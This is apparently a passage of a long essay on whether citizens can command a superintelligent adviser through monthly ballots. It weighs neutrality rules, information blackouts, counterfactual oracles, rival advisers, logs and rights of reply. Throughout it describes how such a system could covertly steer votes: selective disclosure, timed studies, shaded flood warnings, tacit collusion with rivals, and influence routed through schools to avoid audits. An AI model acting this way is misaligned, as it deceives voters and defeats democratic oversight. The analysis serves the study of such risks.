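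None of the four meanings of neutrality works well here. Giving both sides equal space doesn't help much if the system writes both. Weighting the sides by the evidence depends on records of how fairly the system has valued land, and the system keeps those records. If the system gives no verdict, it can still choose which cases to describe. It could step aside, as a judge with a personal interest does, but popular command provides no second adviser to take over.

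Researchers have begun to look for this kind of bias in current models. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji ran about 20,000 queries on four widely used models. The models strongly tended to link positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with competitors' in word-association tasks. The preference also appeared when the models evaluated job candidates and proposals for security software.

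The bias disappeared when the researchers used the developer API, where models often didn't recognise which model they were. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor, it favoured the competitor. This suggests that current models favour whatever name they think is theirs, rather than protecting a real interest. An auditor who tests models through the API, as the midterm testers partly did, could therefore miss a bias that ordinary users encounter. Removing the name might remove the bias in a chatbot, but a superintelligence would understand that a ballot about the country's only such system was about itself.

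Other studies have found a preference for AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recommend AI-related options disproportionately often when people ask for advice, and overestimate salaries in AI jobs compared with similar jobs outside AI. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films, and found that they tended to prefer items with AI-written descriptions. If the system summarised public submissions on land purchases, it might therefore give more weight to those written with its help.

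These studies show that a model can favour itself or AI in general without being told to, and that nobody would notice without a test designed to find it. But none of them tested a ballot question, and favouring AI careers is very different from campaigning for more power.

Developers' rules cover part of this. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to favour the company's interests when it advises people, and it asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But it also gives its official processes the final say on how to oversee and correct Claude, subject to the law. If voters were deciding whether to transfer that control to a public body, the system would have to brief them fairly on replacing the people whose judgement it had learned to trust.

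The Swiss booklet may be the most useful precedent for these ballots, because the citizens' committee supplies its own arguments. People who want to keep the magistrates could write their case, and the system would have to pass it on unchanged to anyone who asked. They would still need evidence that didn't come from the system. A public land office could provide some of it by keeping its own record of every valuation and complaint and publishing that record before the vote.

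## Would keeping the system silent before a vote help?

Neutrality rules try to control what the system tells voters. A country could instead stop it from telling them anything for a while. An information blackout is a period or a subject on which the system must stay silent so as not to affect a vote. It could take several forms:

- The system says nothing to anyone for the last few days before a ballot.
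- It answers other questions all month but none about flood defences or ageing research.
- It refuses to help a randomly chosen group of citizens and helps everyone else as usual.
- It talks about everything except who is going to win.

### Silences that already exist

Many countries already have a campaign silence just before an election, and some restrict opinion polls too. A 1977 French law banned publishing polls in the week before a vote. By the 1997 parliamentary election, French voters could read the forbidden polls on a Swiss newspaper's website, and in 2002 parliament cut the ban to voting day and the day before. Italy still bans publishing polls in the last fifteen days. These laws restrict publishing polls, not conducting them, so parties can commission their own and know more than voters do.

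A silence before a vote can also leave a lie uncorrected. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It was apparently an AI fake. The country's 48-hour campaign silence had begun, which made the recording harder to rebut before the vote. His party lost, although nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

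From 72 hours before a vote until 24 hours after it, Brazil's national electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, bans the publication of new AI-made content that uses a candidate's image or voice, even if it is labelled (*Resolução nº 23.755*, 2026). The judge Dias Toffoli called this "technological silence", according to the court's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). The resolution also bars AI providers from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks.

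Chatbots went on ranking candidates after the ban. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) put the same questions to seven chatbots in March, before the rules took effect, and again in May. The share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates rose from 66 per cent to about 78. Meta AI had blocked election questions in March, but by May, after Meta had switched it to a new model, it ranked candidates in every answer. The researchers asked only about a dozen questions and counted any kind of ranking, which could include listing candidates by their standing in the polls. Still, Meta AI's reversal shows how easily a chatbot's silence can end when it depends on one company's software.

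In 2024, Google tried having its Gemini chatbot refuse election questions. Engadget's *Google’s Gemini will steer clear of election talk* (2024) reported that Gemini wouldn't give even interesting facts about that year's US presidential election, while ChatGPT answered the same request with a long list. Gemini also refused to discuss the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024).

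Google has since dropped the general refusal. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares the companies' published policies but does not test whether the chatbots follow them. It finds that Gemini may now answer election questions, mostly by sending people to outside sources. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), written by a Google vice-president, promises polling locations, registration deadlines and live results in Gemini and Google's search tools. OpenAI and Anthropic also aim to answer election questions. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published no election policy for their chatbots.

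Some refusals remain, and not all are deliberate. On 28 October 2026, Google's AI Mode, a feature of its search engine, wouldn't say who won the 2020 presidential election, although Gemini correctly named Joe Biden (TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026)). Google called it a technical problem. IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'* points out that the refusal came to light eleven days after Trump bragged about his power over the company, but that no evidence connects the two. People who relied on a single adviser would have even more reason to wonder why it had stopped answering.

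### What voters lose

The best evidence on what happens when people lose a source of political information comes from social media. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the US presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

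People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, by about a fifth of the gap in news knowledge between people with and without a college degree. They may also have believed fewer false stories, but the evidence was too weak to meet the researchers' threshold. Effects on polarisation and turnout were close to zero.

Leaving Facebook didn't lead people to better sources. They spent about one extra minute a day on news apps and eight on social media apps other than Instagram. They reported getting political information slightly less often overall, partly because they saw less from newspapers and broadcasters.

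The effect on votes is less certain. Leaving Facebook seemed to lower Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.16 points, but the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. On the monthly ballot, 1.16 points would be 116,000 votes, enough for research to overturn the defences' narrow lead. Silence could therefore decide a close vote, just as advice can.

In a smaller Facebook experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and two co-authors ran before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving the platform did reduce polarisation on political issues, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The 2024 paper suggests that people get so much political information from other sources during a presidential campaign that losing one source matters less. A ballot on flood defences would probably get much less coverage than either election.

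Losing the superintelligence would also hurt voters more than losing Facebook, which mostly passes on what others have written. Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races that the news barely covers. If newspapers had shrunk because everyone asked the system instead, most races would get that little coverage.

If the system were silent, other persuaders would take its place, and they might be less careful with the truth. If a fake video of a collapsing embankment spread two days before the vote, the system couldn't tell anyone that it was fake. The country could make an exception for corrections, but if thirty false claims were circulating, the system could steer the vote by choosing which to correct. It would be safer for an electoral court to choose the claims and ask the system only for evidence about them.

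### Influence from before the silence

A short silence would leave most of the system's earlier influence in place. Gentzkow makes a similar point about his own results in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*. He thinks the platforms may have polarised people in earlier years, even if using them just before the election had little effect.

The rate at which effects faded in the chatbot experiments suggests roughly how long a silence would have to last. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* reports that a third to a half of the effect remains after a month. If the effect fades by a constant proportion each day, three days of silence would remove 7 to 10 per cent of it.

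Suppose the system's advice has moved 300,000 votes to research. After three days of silence, 270,000 to 280,000 of those votes would remain, and about 100,000 are enough to change the result. Even at the faster rate of decay, the effect would take a month to shrink to 100,000, and by then the next ballot is due. People may forget faster in the first few days, which would make a short silence more useful than these figures suggest. But a system that wanted to steer the vote would know the date and could persuade people well before the silence began.

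Keeping the system silent on a subject for the whole campaign would deal better with early persuasion. The system would stop discussing flood defences as soon as they were on the ballot, but it would have spent years answering questions about rivers before anybody proposed a vote.

### What the silence has to cover

The choice of when a silence starts can favour one side. Suppose the northern river reaches its thirty-year high on a Tuesday, and the system's report that morning would move 200,000 votes towards the flood defences. Voters would hear the report if the silence started on Wednesday, but not if it started on Monday. An official who could pick the date after seeing the weather forecast could decide the result, and so could a system that advised the official. Fixing the dates a year ahead removes that choice, although the system could still time its own studies to finish before or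 after the deadline.

Someone also has to decide which questions are about the vote. A narrow rule would block "Should I vote for research?" and allow "Will there soon be a treatment for my father?", which may matter more to the woman who asks it. A broad rule would block her question too, even if she only wants to plan his care. Google's 2024 restrictions were so broad that they stopped Gemini from discussing an assassination attempt.

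Some messages can't stop before a vote. If the river is about to burst its banks, the system has to warn the people who live beside it, and few messages would win more votes for flood defences. A system trying to get them built could send warnings when the chance of a flood reached 10 per cent instead of the usual 20, and defend each warning as cautious.

The same difficulty arises with everything else the system runs. It might assign schoolchildren a project on the river, offer the father a place in a drug trial, or send a bus on a longer route because the road is flooded. None of these is about the ballot, but each could change a vote. In the Yale experiment, ordinary summaries of history shifted readers' political opinions, which suggests that the effect needn't be deliberate. To prevent this kind of influence, the country would have to close its schools and clinics before every vote.

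### Refusing only to forecast the result

Of the four forms, silence about the result would hinder voters least, because they can compare defences with research without knowing which is ahead. It would also stop the system from deciding a vote by choosing which of two self-fulfilling forecasts to publish.

The rule would have to cover other people's forecasts too. NPR reports that in the midterm tests by Innovating for the Public Good, all seven chatbots commonly cited betting markets when people asked who was winning. Tim Chambers, who worked on the study, found this troubling because people can manipulate such markets. In Brazil, ITS Rio recorded an answer from the chatbot Perplexity that put betting odds favouring Flávio Bolsonaro next to polls in which Lula led the first round. A system that made no forecast of its own could still influence voters by choosing whether to mention the odds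 or the polls first.

### A group that votes without the system

Keeping the system silent towards a small random group would help to measure its influence, but wouldn't protect the vote. Suppose the electoral office picks 100,000 of the ten million voters at random, the system doesn't help them for the month before the ballot, and officials count their votes separately. Research gets 49 per cent in this group and 51.5 per cent among everyone else, so it wins.

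The gap suggests that a month of the system's help moved 2.5 per cent of voters, or about 250,000 people, and that the defences would have won without it. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.3 points in a group this large, though it could easily produce one of 2.5 points in a group of only 1,000.

Serving in the group should be compulsory, like jury service. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 experiment, and only 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to leave the platform for the payment offered. They may not be typical voters. If the lottery drew one voter in a hundred each month, an average citizen would serve about once in ten years.

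Some members would cheat. In the 2020 experiment, 15 to 20 per cent of the people paid to stay off the platform still used it on a typical day, and the paid group's use fell by about 83 per cent compared with the others. Allcott and colleagues scaled up the effect to correct for this. If the group also cut its use of the system by 83 per cent, a gap of 2.5 points would imply a full effect of about 3 points.

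A more serious difficulty is spillover between people. A woman in the group can't ask the system about floods, but her husband can, and they talk over dinner. Her newspaper's reporters use it too. Suppose that research would get 47 per cent if nobody used the system, and that conversations with people who use it raise the group's figure to 49. Officials would then measure a gap of 2.5 points when the system's total influence was 4.5.

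The country could reduce spillovers by choosing whole towns at random, so that neighbours lose the system's help together, but this would make the estimate much less precise. If the 100,000 people chosen live in twenty towns, and support for research typically varies by about five points from town to town, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 2.2 points. Comparing each town with its own past votes would improve the precision. Some spillovers would remain, because national news would still reach every town.

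Even a perfect comparison would miss part of the system's influence. Everyone in the group has had the same years of advice as other voters, so the difference between them reflects only the latest month. A small group also couldn't show what would happen if the system went silent for everybody. Allcott and colleagues give a similar warning about their own experiment, because removing a platform altogether could change what news outlets cover. A system could also hide its influence by keeping its private advice neutral and working through schools and the news, which reach both groups.

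The gap also doesn't show whether the influence was bad, since a fair briefing could produce it. A pattern over many ballots would be more informative. If the system's help favoured the easier project in 90 ballots out of 120, the pattern would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Investigators would still have to check whether well-informed voters prefer projects that finish on time.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

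Another design uses silence to remove the system's reason to steer people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could manipulate its users into giving it more control. They proposed a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

Every time the oracle writes an answer, a chance event decides whether to hide it. Usually, people read the answer, and the oracle scores zero whatever happens next. Occasionally, perhaps one time in fifty, nobody sees it. An automatic checker stores the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer for accuracy. The reward is

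*R = I × S(F, o)*

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, *o* is the answer, *F* is the true value, and *S* is a scoring rule that rewards the best honest estimate. One such rule is minus the squared error. The oracle gets its highest expected score by giving the value it would expect if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing from changing people's minds, because it scores zero whenever they see what it wrote.

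This would change how the system forecasts a vote. In the earlier example where only forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent come true, a counterfactual oracle would answer 51 per cent, the share the defences get if nobody publishes a forecast. That answer would be wrong once people read it, and it would still influence the vote, but the oracle would have no incentive to favour either side.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error in a small simulation. An oracle predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies, and favorable predictions attracted customers and investors. A company on course for a profit of 6 made 7.8 after the oracle published a forecast of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

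This kind of error is useful in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If the oracle predicts 400 flood deaths and voters respond by building embankments, fewer people die and the prediction turns out to be wrong. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its published answers would have a reason to avoid such a warning.

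The design works only for questions that the checker can settle, such as how high the river will rise by March. The checker couldn't settle whether a father's care matters more than a flood risk. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, where the answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Similarly, the checker could score a claim on the ballot about what research would achieve only if voters had funded the research without reading the claim. If voters who hadn't read the claim always chose the defences, the oracle would have no incentive to be accurate about research.

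A hidden answer must also be hidden from everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then expect people to know the second one's answer. Under popular command, hiding one voter's reply achieves nothing if her neighbour can read his, so the system would have to hide its replies from the whole country. If it did this on one ballot in fifty, it would have only two or three such ballots to learn from in ten years, and the score for a claim about ageing research might not arrive for thirty years.

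*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the system works out its answer as if nobody would read it, although people always do. That avoids real blackouts, but the answer then depends on the system's model of an uninformed country, which nobody could compare with a real one. Both versions also assume that the system cares only about its score. A system with other aims could still use its answers to pursue them.

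### Where silence is practical

Banning the system from forecasting the result would be practical even with monthly ballots, since voters would lose little and officials could easily spot a breach. Silencing the system for several weeks could work before a rare vote, such as a referendum every few years, if people still had good newspapers and independent experts. Monthly ballots leave no time for that, and a silence of a few days would mostly deprive voters of answers while the system's earlier advice still influenced them.

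The random group seems more useful than any general blackout. Only one voter in a hundred would go without the system's help for a month, and a court could use the resulting estimate of the system's influence when somebody challenges a result. The estimate would probably be too low because of spillovers, so a large gap would be strong evidence that the system had influenced the vote, while a small one would prove little. The country would also have to start early, because after twenty years with one adviser, the people drawn by lot might have no other source of information. Their votes would then show how people choose with no information rather than how they would have chosen without the system.

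## Would several competing advisers protect voters?

A country could give voters several competing advisers that can expose one another's mistakes and omissions, instead of keeping the system silent and depriving voters of its help. How well this works depends on whether an adviser misleads people because it is wrong or because it leaves out some of what it knows, since rivals don't correct both faults equally well.

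### One source that is usually right

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that one option on the ballot is better, that each voter has the same chance of picking it, above 50 per cent, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows, because the mistakes largely cancel out. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters 98 per cent. With 1,001 voters, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion elections.

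Voters' errors don't cancel out if something misleads everybody at once. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) keeps the voters competent but gives them all the same evidence. In an example from the 2002 draft, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime, and extra jurors don't help because they all see the same hair. The paper proves that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that an ideal reader of the evidence would reach the right verdict.

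Suppose all ten million voters rely on the system's briefing, which points to the better option 90 per cent of the time. Each voter reads the briefing correctly 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right if the briefing is right and most voters read it correctly, or if the briefing is wrong and most voters misread it.

| Number of voters | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, one shared briefing |
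| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 90% |

A single voter would hardly notice the difference between 60 and 58 per cent, but the electorate of ten million becomes about as reliable as 40 independent voters. Over ten years, it would choose the worse option in about 12 of 120 monthly ballots. Teaching everyone to read briefings perfectly wouldn't change that error rate.

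Voters couldn't tell from the count whether the briefing was misleading. When the briefing is misleading, the worse option wins by six million votes to four million, the same margin by which the better option wins the rest of the time. Discussing the briefing wouldn't help either if everything voters say comes from it. Dietrich and List count discussion as part of the shared evidence in their model.

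Condorcet assumed that voters judge independently, though even without the system they would share newspapers and campaign slogans. An adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time might therefore be an improvement. But all its mistakes would carry over into the vote, and a system that was steering voters could choose which 12 ballots to be wrong about.

Several independent advisers would reduce these mistakes a lot. If voters followed the majority of three advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time, the advice would be right 97 per cent of the time and would mislead the country in three or four ballots instead of 12. With five advisers, that would fall to about one.

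### How alike are today's models?

Current AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, when random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

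Newer models also tend to make mistakes together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two replies was better. On one test set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their majority verdict was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely better than one model alone, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

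Following the majority of advisers can even be less accurate than following the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model had the correct answer to 98 per cent of the questions. A voter who consulted all 15 would therefore nearly always see the right answer, but she couldn't reliably identify it by picking the most common one.

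Weaker models can be useful alongside stronger ones because they get different questions wrong. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, much less accurate models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's evidence went from being worth 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90 to 91.5 per cent. The result is relevant to a country with one superintelligence and several ordinary chatbots, though the gain in accuracy was small.

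Models from competing companies also make similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 already settled questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. This overstates how far they share faults, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction.

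Political questions often have no correct answer for models to agree on, but the models can still lean the same way. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputes, such as the one over Kashmir, and all nine leaned the same way on eight of them. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that seven of eight models, all except Grok, leaned left in role-played scenarios. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) studied six chatbots and the 2026 Swedish election. The chatbots tended towards the positions of the largest party, the Social Democrats, although Grok's answers were equally close to those of the right-wing Moderates.

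Models may differ more when they have to decide on an actual proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave a political questionnaire to 66 models, and the leading ones agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians from the same party do. He then gave leading models the official booklets for 48 past Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision 98 per cent of the time and Grok 60 per cent. Grok voted no on all but three proposals, whether they were progressive or conservative. Some models may have seen the results in training. Even so, an adviser that opposes all change would slant its advice on a ballot about new embankments differently from its rivals.

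Some of the variety among advisers comes from the models' owners. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government in *Measuring Political Stance*, while most of the other models opposed it. Such an adviser could point out things its rivals leave out, provided voters know who owns it.

### When rivals force each other to disclose

Competition can do more about an adviser that knows the truth and hides it. The honest adviser described earlier used a narrow storm study to win flood defences 60 ballots in a hundred instead of 30. The study did this by leaving voters exactly 50 per cent sure of the defences whenever its answer was yes.

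Suppose a rival adviser wants ageing research to win. It can commission a test so demanding that the defences pass in only one in 15 of the cases where they are the better choice, and in none of the others. If the defences fail the test, voters who were 50 per cent sure that the defences were better become about 48 per cent sure, and they choose research. With this test, the defences win two ballots in a hundred instead of 60.

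The adviser that wants defences would do better to publish a full study, which guarantees it the 30 ballots in which defences are better. The rival can likewise guarantee itself the other 70 by publishing a full study. So once neither adviser can gain by changing its study, defences win in exactly those 30 cases, and voters are right every time.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove this for any number of advisers with exactly opposed aims, when a question has two possible answers and the advisers care at all which studies are done. Their proof covers advisers who commission their studies independently. Ravindran and Cui report that Gentzkow and Kamenica reached a similar result in 2017 for advisers who can also tailor their evidence to a rival's. Gentzkow and Kamenica also showed that extra competition never reduces what people learn in that setting.

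The result depends on several conditions. If two advisers both want the defences, neither has a reason to spoil the other's storm study, and the defences can go on winning 60 times. Advisers may also have nothing to gain from disclosure if each cares only about its side's share of the vote and that share rises in exact proportion to voters' confidence. An honest study cannot change voters' confidence on average, so neither adviser can raise its expected share, and both may stay silent. Ravindran and Cui call this a knife-edge case, since even a small bonus for winning would normally restore the incentive to disclose.

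Advisers also need suitable studies to choose from. If each can run only a few kinds, adding an opponent can leave voters knowing less. But under a mild technical condition, a version of the result still holds if each adviser has only one kind of study, such as a simple clinical trial, and can repeat it as often as it likes.

Finally, rivals can't disclose what none of them knows. If every adviser has learned the same wrong figure for the strength of the old riverbanks, one that wants research to win will repeat it as readily as one that wants defences. Catching such shared mistakes requires advisers with different sources, because opposed aims only protect against concealment.

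### What happens when people hear both sides

There is much less evidence about people who hear two opposing AI advocates than about people who hear one. No one in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues talked to both chatbots. If every voter had, and the effects had simply added up, Trump's gain of 1.4 points would have reduced Harris's gain from 2.1 points to 0.7, or 70,000 votes in an electorate of ten million. That is fewer than the roughly 100,000 that research needs in the monthly ballot, but the effects might not add up this way.

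In the closest test, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either talking to one AI consultant or watching two AIs argue opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by about 15 per cent among people with mainstream views of the pandemic and by about 5 per cent among sceptics. Mainstream participants were less accurate than sceptics after talking to the consultant, but the two groups were about equally accurate after a debate. The evidence that debate narrowed this gap was weak, though, and participants did not vote.

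A contest between advisers can reward things other than being right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that when two models spoke in turn, the second had an advantage. A country could address this by choosing the order at random. The paper also found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already leaned towards, which would be harder to deal with. If every available model leaned towards medical research, the one that had to argue for embankments would be the weaker advocate, however good the case for embankments was.

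Facts seem to matter a lot. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Its effect did not detectably change when its replies were cut to about half the length, when the exchange was presented as a debate, or when people were told openly that it would try to persuade them. Only removing the facts clearly weakened its effect. This is encouraging for the side with the better evidence, but most conspiracy theories are false, so the AI had nearly all the facts on its side. In the British experiments, the number of claims seemed to matter more than their accuracy, so an adviser that quickly produces plausible claims could beat a more careful one unless somebody checks the claims.

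Voters might also see a disagreement that isn't real, because a company can make one model speak in several voices. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, the October 2026 research agenda for chatbots of this kind, recommends doing so. It describes a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answering side by side, so that users have to compare views rather than accept one finished answer. Usually the same model would produce all four answers, so if its evidence was misleading, all four would probably repeat the mistake.

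The agenda warns that the variety must be real and not "theatrical". It cites a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues in which a group of AI agents shifted opinions more than a single agent did. A panel that agrees could therefore put more pressure on a voter than one adviser. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) found that people became more open to an argument after they watched another AI agent, in the same position as themselves, be persuaded by it. Before that agent was persuaded, they were less receptive than people who saw no such agent. Someone could stage this before a ballot, using an adviser that raises objections at first and changes its mind a few days later.

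Nobody yet knows how people would respond to several voices over months. Researchers have mostly judged multi-voice systems by automated scores or expert ratings, and the agenda's first priority is to test them against single-voice chatbots with real users over long periods.

### Unequal advisers and advisers that agree

Competing advisers protect voters only if voters listen to more than one. Suppose two equally persuasive advisers support opposite sides, and each wins over 3% of its users. Eight million people use the adviser that favours research, and two million use the one that favours the defences. Research gains 240,000 votes and the defences gain 60,000, a difference of 180,000, which is enough to overturn the defences' lead. If people instead chose advisers that shared their politics, the totals might balance, but few people would hear the other side's case.

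The country could show two advisers' answers side by side by default, though voters would have more to read. It would have to do this early, before one adviser dominates. Gradwohl and colleagues note that social media tends towards natural monopolies because people want to be on the network their friends use. This effect is weaker for a chatbot, but an adviser that also runs the clinics and the buses would have a similar advantage over newcomers.

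Competing advisers protect voters less when one system is far ahead of the rest. Suppose that system announces that a new drug will halve the rate of dementia within ten years, but its reasoning is too difficult for any other adviser to follow. Rivals can say that they couldn't confirm the claim, but they can't show that it is wrong, so voters have to decide whom to trust. Rivals are more useful when the stronger system has to support its claims with tests they can repeat, such as a trial that any hospital can run. That requirement would exclude some true claims that only the stronger system can understand.

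Equally capable advisers may have the same interests. Suppose two companies' systems take turns carrying out the monthly decisions, and both companies earn more when projects finish on time. Each would then rather pay out research grants than build embankments. Both could slant their advice the same way without contacting each other, so an investigator looking for secret messages would find none. Even advisers with different interests may learn that if one exposes a rival's omissions this month, the rival will expose its omissions the next. With 120 ballots ahead, both may do better by keeping quiet.

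The country could create opposition by appointing one adviser to argue for each option and scoring each adviser on whether its side wins. This comes close to the conditions of Ravindran and Cui's theorem, but it gives both advisers a reason to steer voters. If one became much more persuasive than the other, voters might be worse off than with a single adviser that had no stake in the outcome. It would be safer to keep the advisers out of any role in carrying out the decision and to let voters question them in public.

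### Checks that need no rival superintelligence

Some protection doesn't require a second system of similar ability. For example, an independent office could keep a log of what the system told each voter. It could collect a copy of every reply from voters' own devices, because the system could edit a log that it kept itself. The office could publish figures for different groups of voters and let approved researchers read samples with names removed. Even without her name, a woman who asked about her father's dementia and the flood risk on her street might be easy to identify, so publishing the full log would be a mistake.

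A log could show that the system gave people in the north a different flood risk from people in the south, published full briefings only when they helped the easier project, or recommended the village wall to a member whom the wall would hurt. If 2 per cent of voters received manipulative replies, a random sample of 100 conversations would miss all of them about 13 per cent of the time, while a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some. Researchers would still have to recognise the manipulative replies, and simply counting which side the replies favoured could mislead them. A log also would not show what the system knew and left out.

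If the office found a slant, telling voters might weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy positions. A simple label made little difference, but a stronger disclosure reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated two points or more. In *Just the Facts*, openly stating that the AI would try to persuade had no detectable effect, so the effect of disclosure may depend on the wording or the subject.

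Human experts and journalists could catch some of the omissions a log can't show. A hydrologist can read the river gauge herself, and a reporter can phone the hospitals that ran the four failed drug trials. Such checks could reveal false measurements, missing studies and projects that went worse than the system reported. Experts and journalists would be less likely to notice a subtle choice of emphasis, or an error in an analysis that no human can follow. If they draft articles with the system's help and accept its figures unchecked, they stop being independent sources.

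A minority of voters with their own information can be enough for the better option to win when the system's briefing is wrong. Suppose that 2.9 million of ten million voters have their own information and 75 per cent of them choose the better option. If the other 7.1 million rely on the briefing and 60 per cent of them choose the worse option, the better option still wins narrowly. This assumes that the independent voters' mistakes don't come from a shared source, such as one newspaper. Gradwohl and colleagues also find that in some cases a platform can decide a vote when nearly all voters are equally well informed, but not when there are large groups whose information differs in quality.

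There is some evidence that people with good information of their own can stay independent of AI. Spiro compared forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus from before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found no sign that errors shared by AI models had spread to the human forecasters. But the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and were much more accurate than the models in the study. People who know little about floods would probably copy an adviser's answer more readily.

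A right of reply would put this outside knowledge in front of voters. The campaigns for defences and for research could each write short replies to the system's main claims, and the system would have to show them unchanged below its own answer. Whenever a voter heard about the successful dementia drug, she would also read that four similar drugs had failed. The experiments give some reason to think this could work, because the second speaker had an advantage and shorter replies were about as persuasive as longer ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also presents its results as support for the view that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

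Replies could correct any error or omission that an opponent knows about. They would do little for people without an organised campaign, such as patients who will need a treatment in thirty years. Campaigns also can't answer claims they never see, and the system makes most of its claims in private, so they would need the log to learn what it was telling people about their side. Even then, if all the dementia trials took place in laboratories run by the system, people outside might not know that four drugs had failed.

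## Do citizens command the system, or only approve what it wants?

Rival advisers, logs and replies from the campaigns would all make it harder for the system to control a vote, but each leaves gaps. If the gaps are wide enough, citizens could keep voting every month and the system could keep obeying them, but the votes would only approve what the system was already aiming at.

### The argument that voters only ratify

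The worry can be set out in six steps.

1. How citizens vote depends on what they believe about the options.
2. What they believe depends on what the system tells them.
3. The system can foresee how each answer it might give would change the vote.
4. It has to give some answer, because silence also affects the vote.
5. So when it chooses its answers, it chooses the result.
6. Citizens therefore approve what the system was aiming at, and the vote would not have gone otherwise.

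Steps 1 and 2 leave out people's values and their sources of information other than the system. Suppose that 4.6 million people would vote for the flood defences whatever they heard, because they think a government must protect homes first, and 4.2 million would vote for ageing research whatever they heard. The other 1.2 million decide on the facts, which they get from the system. Depending on what it tells them, the defences get between 4.6 and 5.8 million of the 10 million votes, so the system can pick the winner. But if 500,000 of those 1.2 million trust a local hydrologist who favours the defences, the defences get at least 5.1 million votes, and the system cannot change the result.

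Step 3 requires only rough forecasts. If the system aims for research to win by 200,000 votes, and its forecasts of the margin are typically off by 100,000, research still wins about 98 times in 100. Step 5 assumes the system has an answer available for each result. A law requiring it to publish every study in full might leave it with only one answer.

The biggest gap comes before step 6, which requires the system to have an aim and act on it. Suppose a system always describes the largest effects first, whichever side they help. It may foresee that its briefing will lead voters to choose research over the defences, and the briefing may well cause that result. But if voters had cared more about nearby dangers, the same briefing would have led them to choose the defences. A system aiming for research to win would have adapted its briefing to those voters, and research would still have won.

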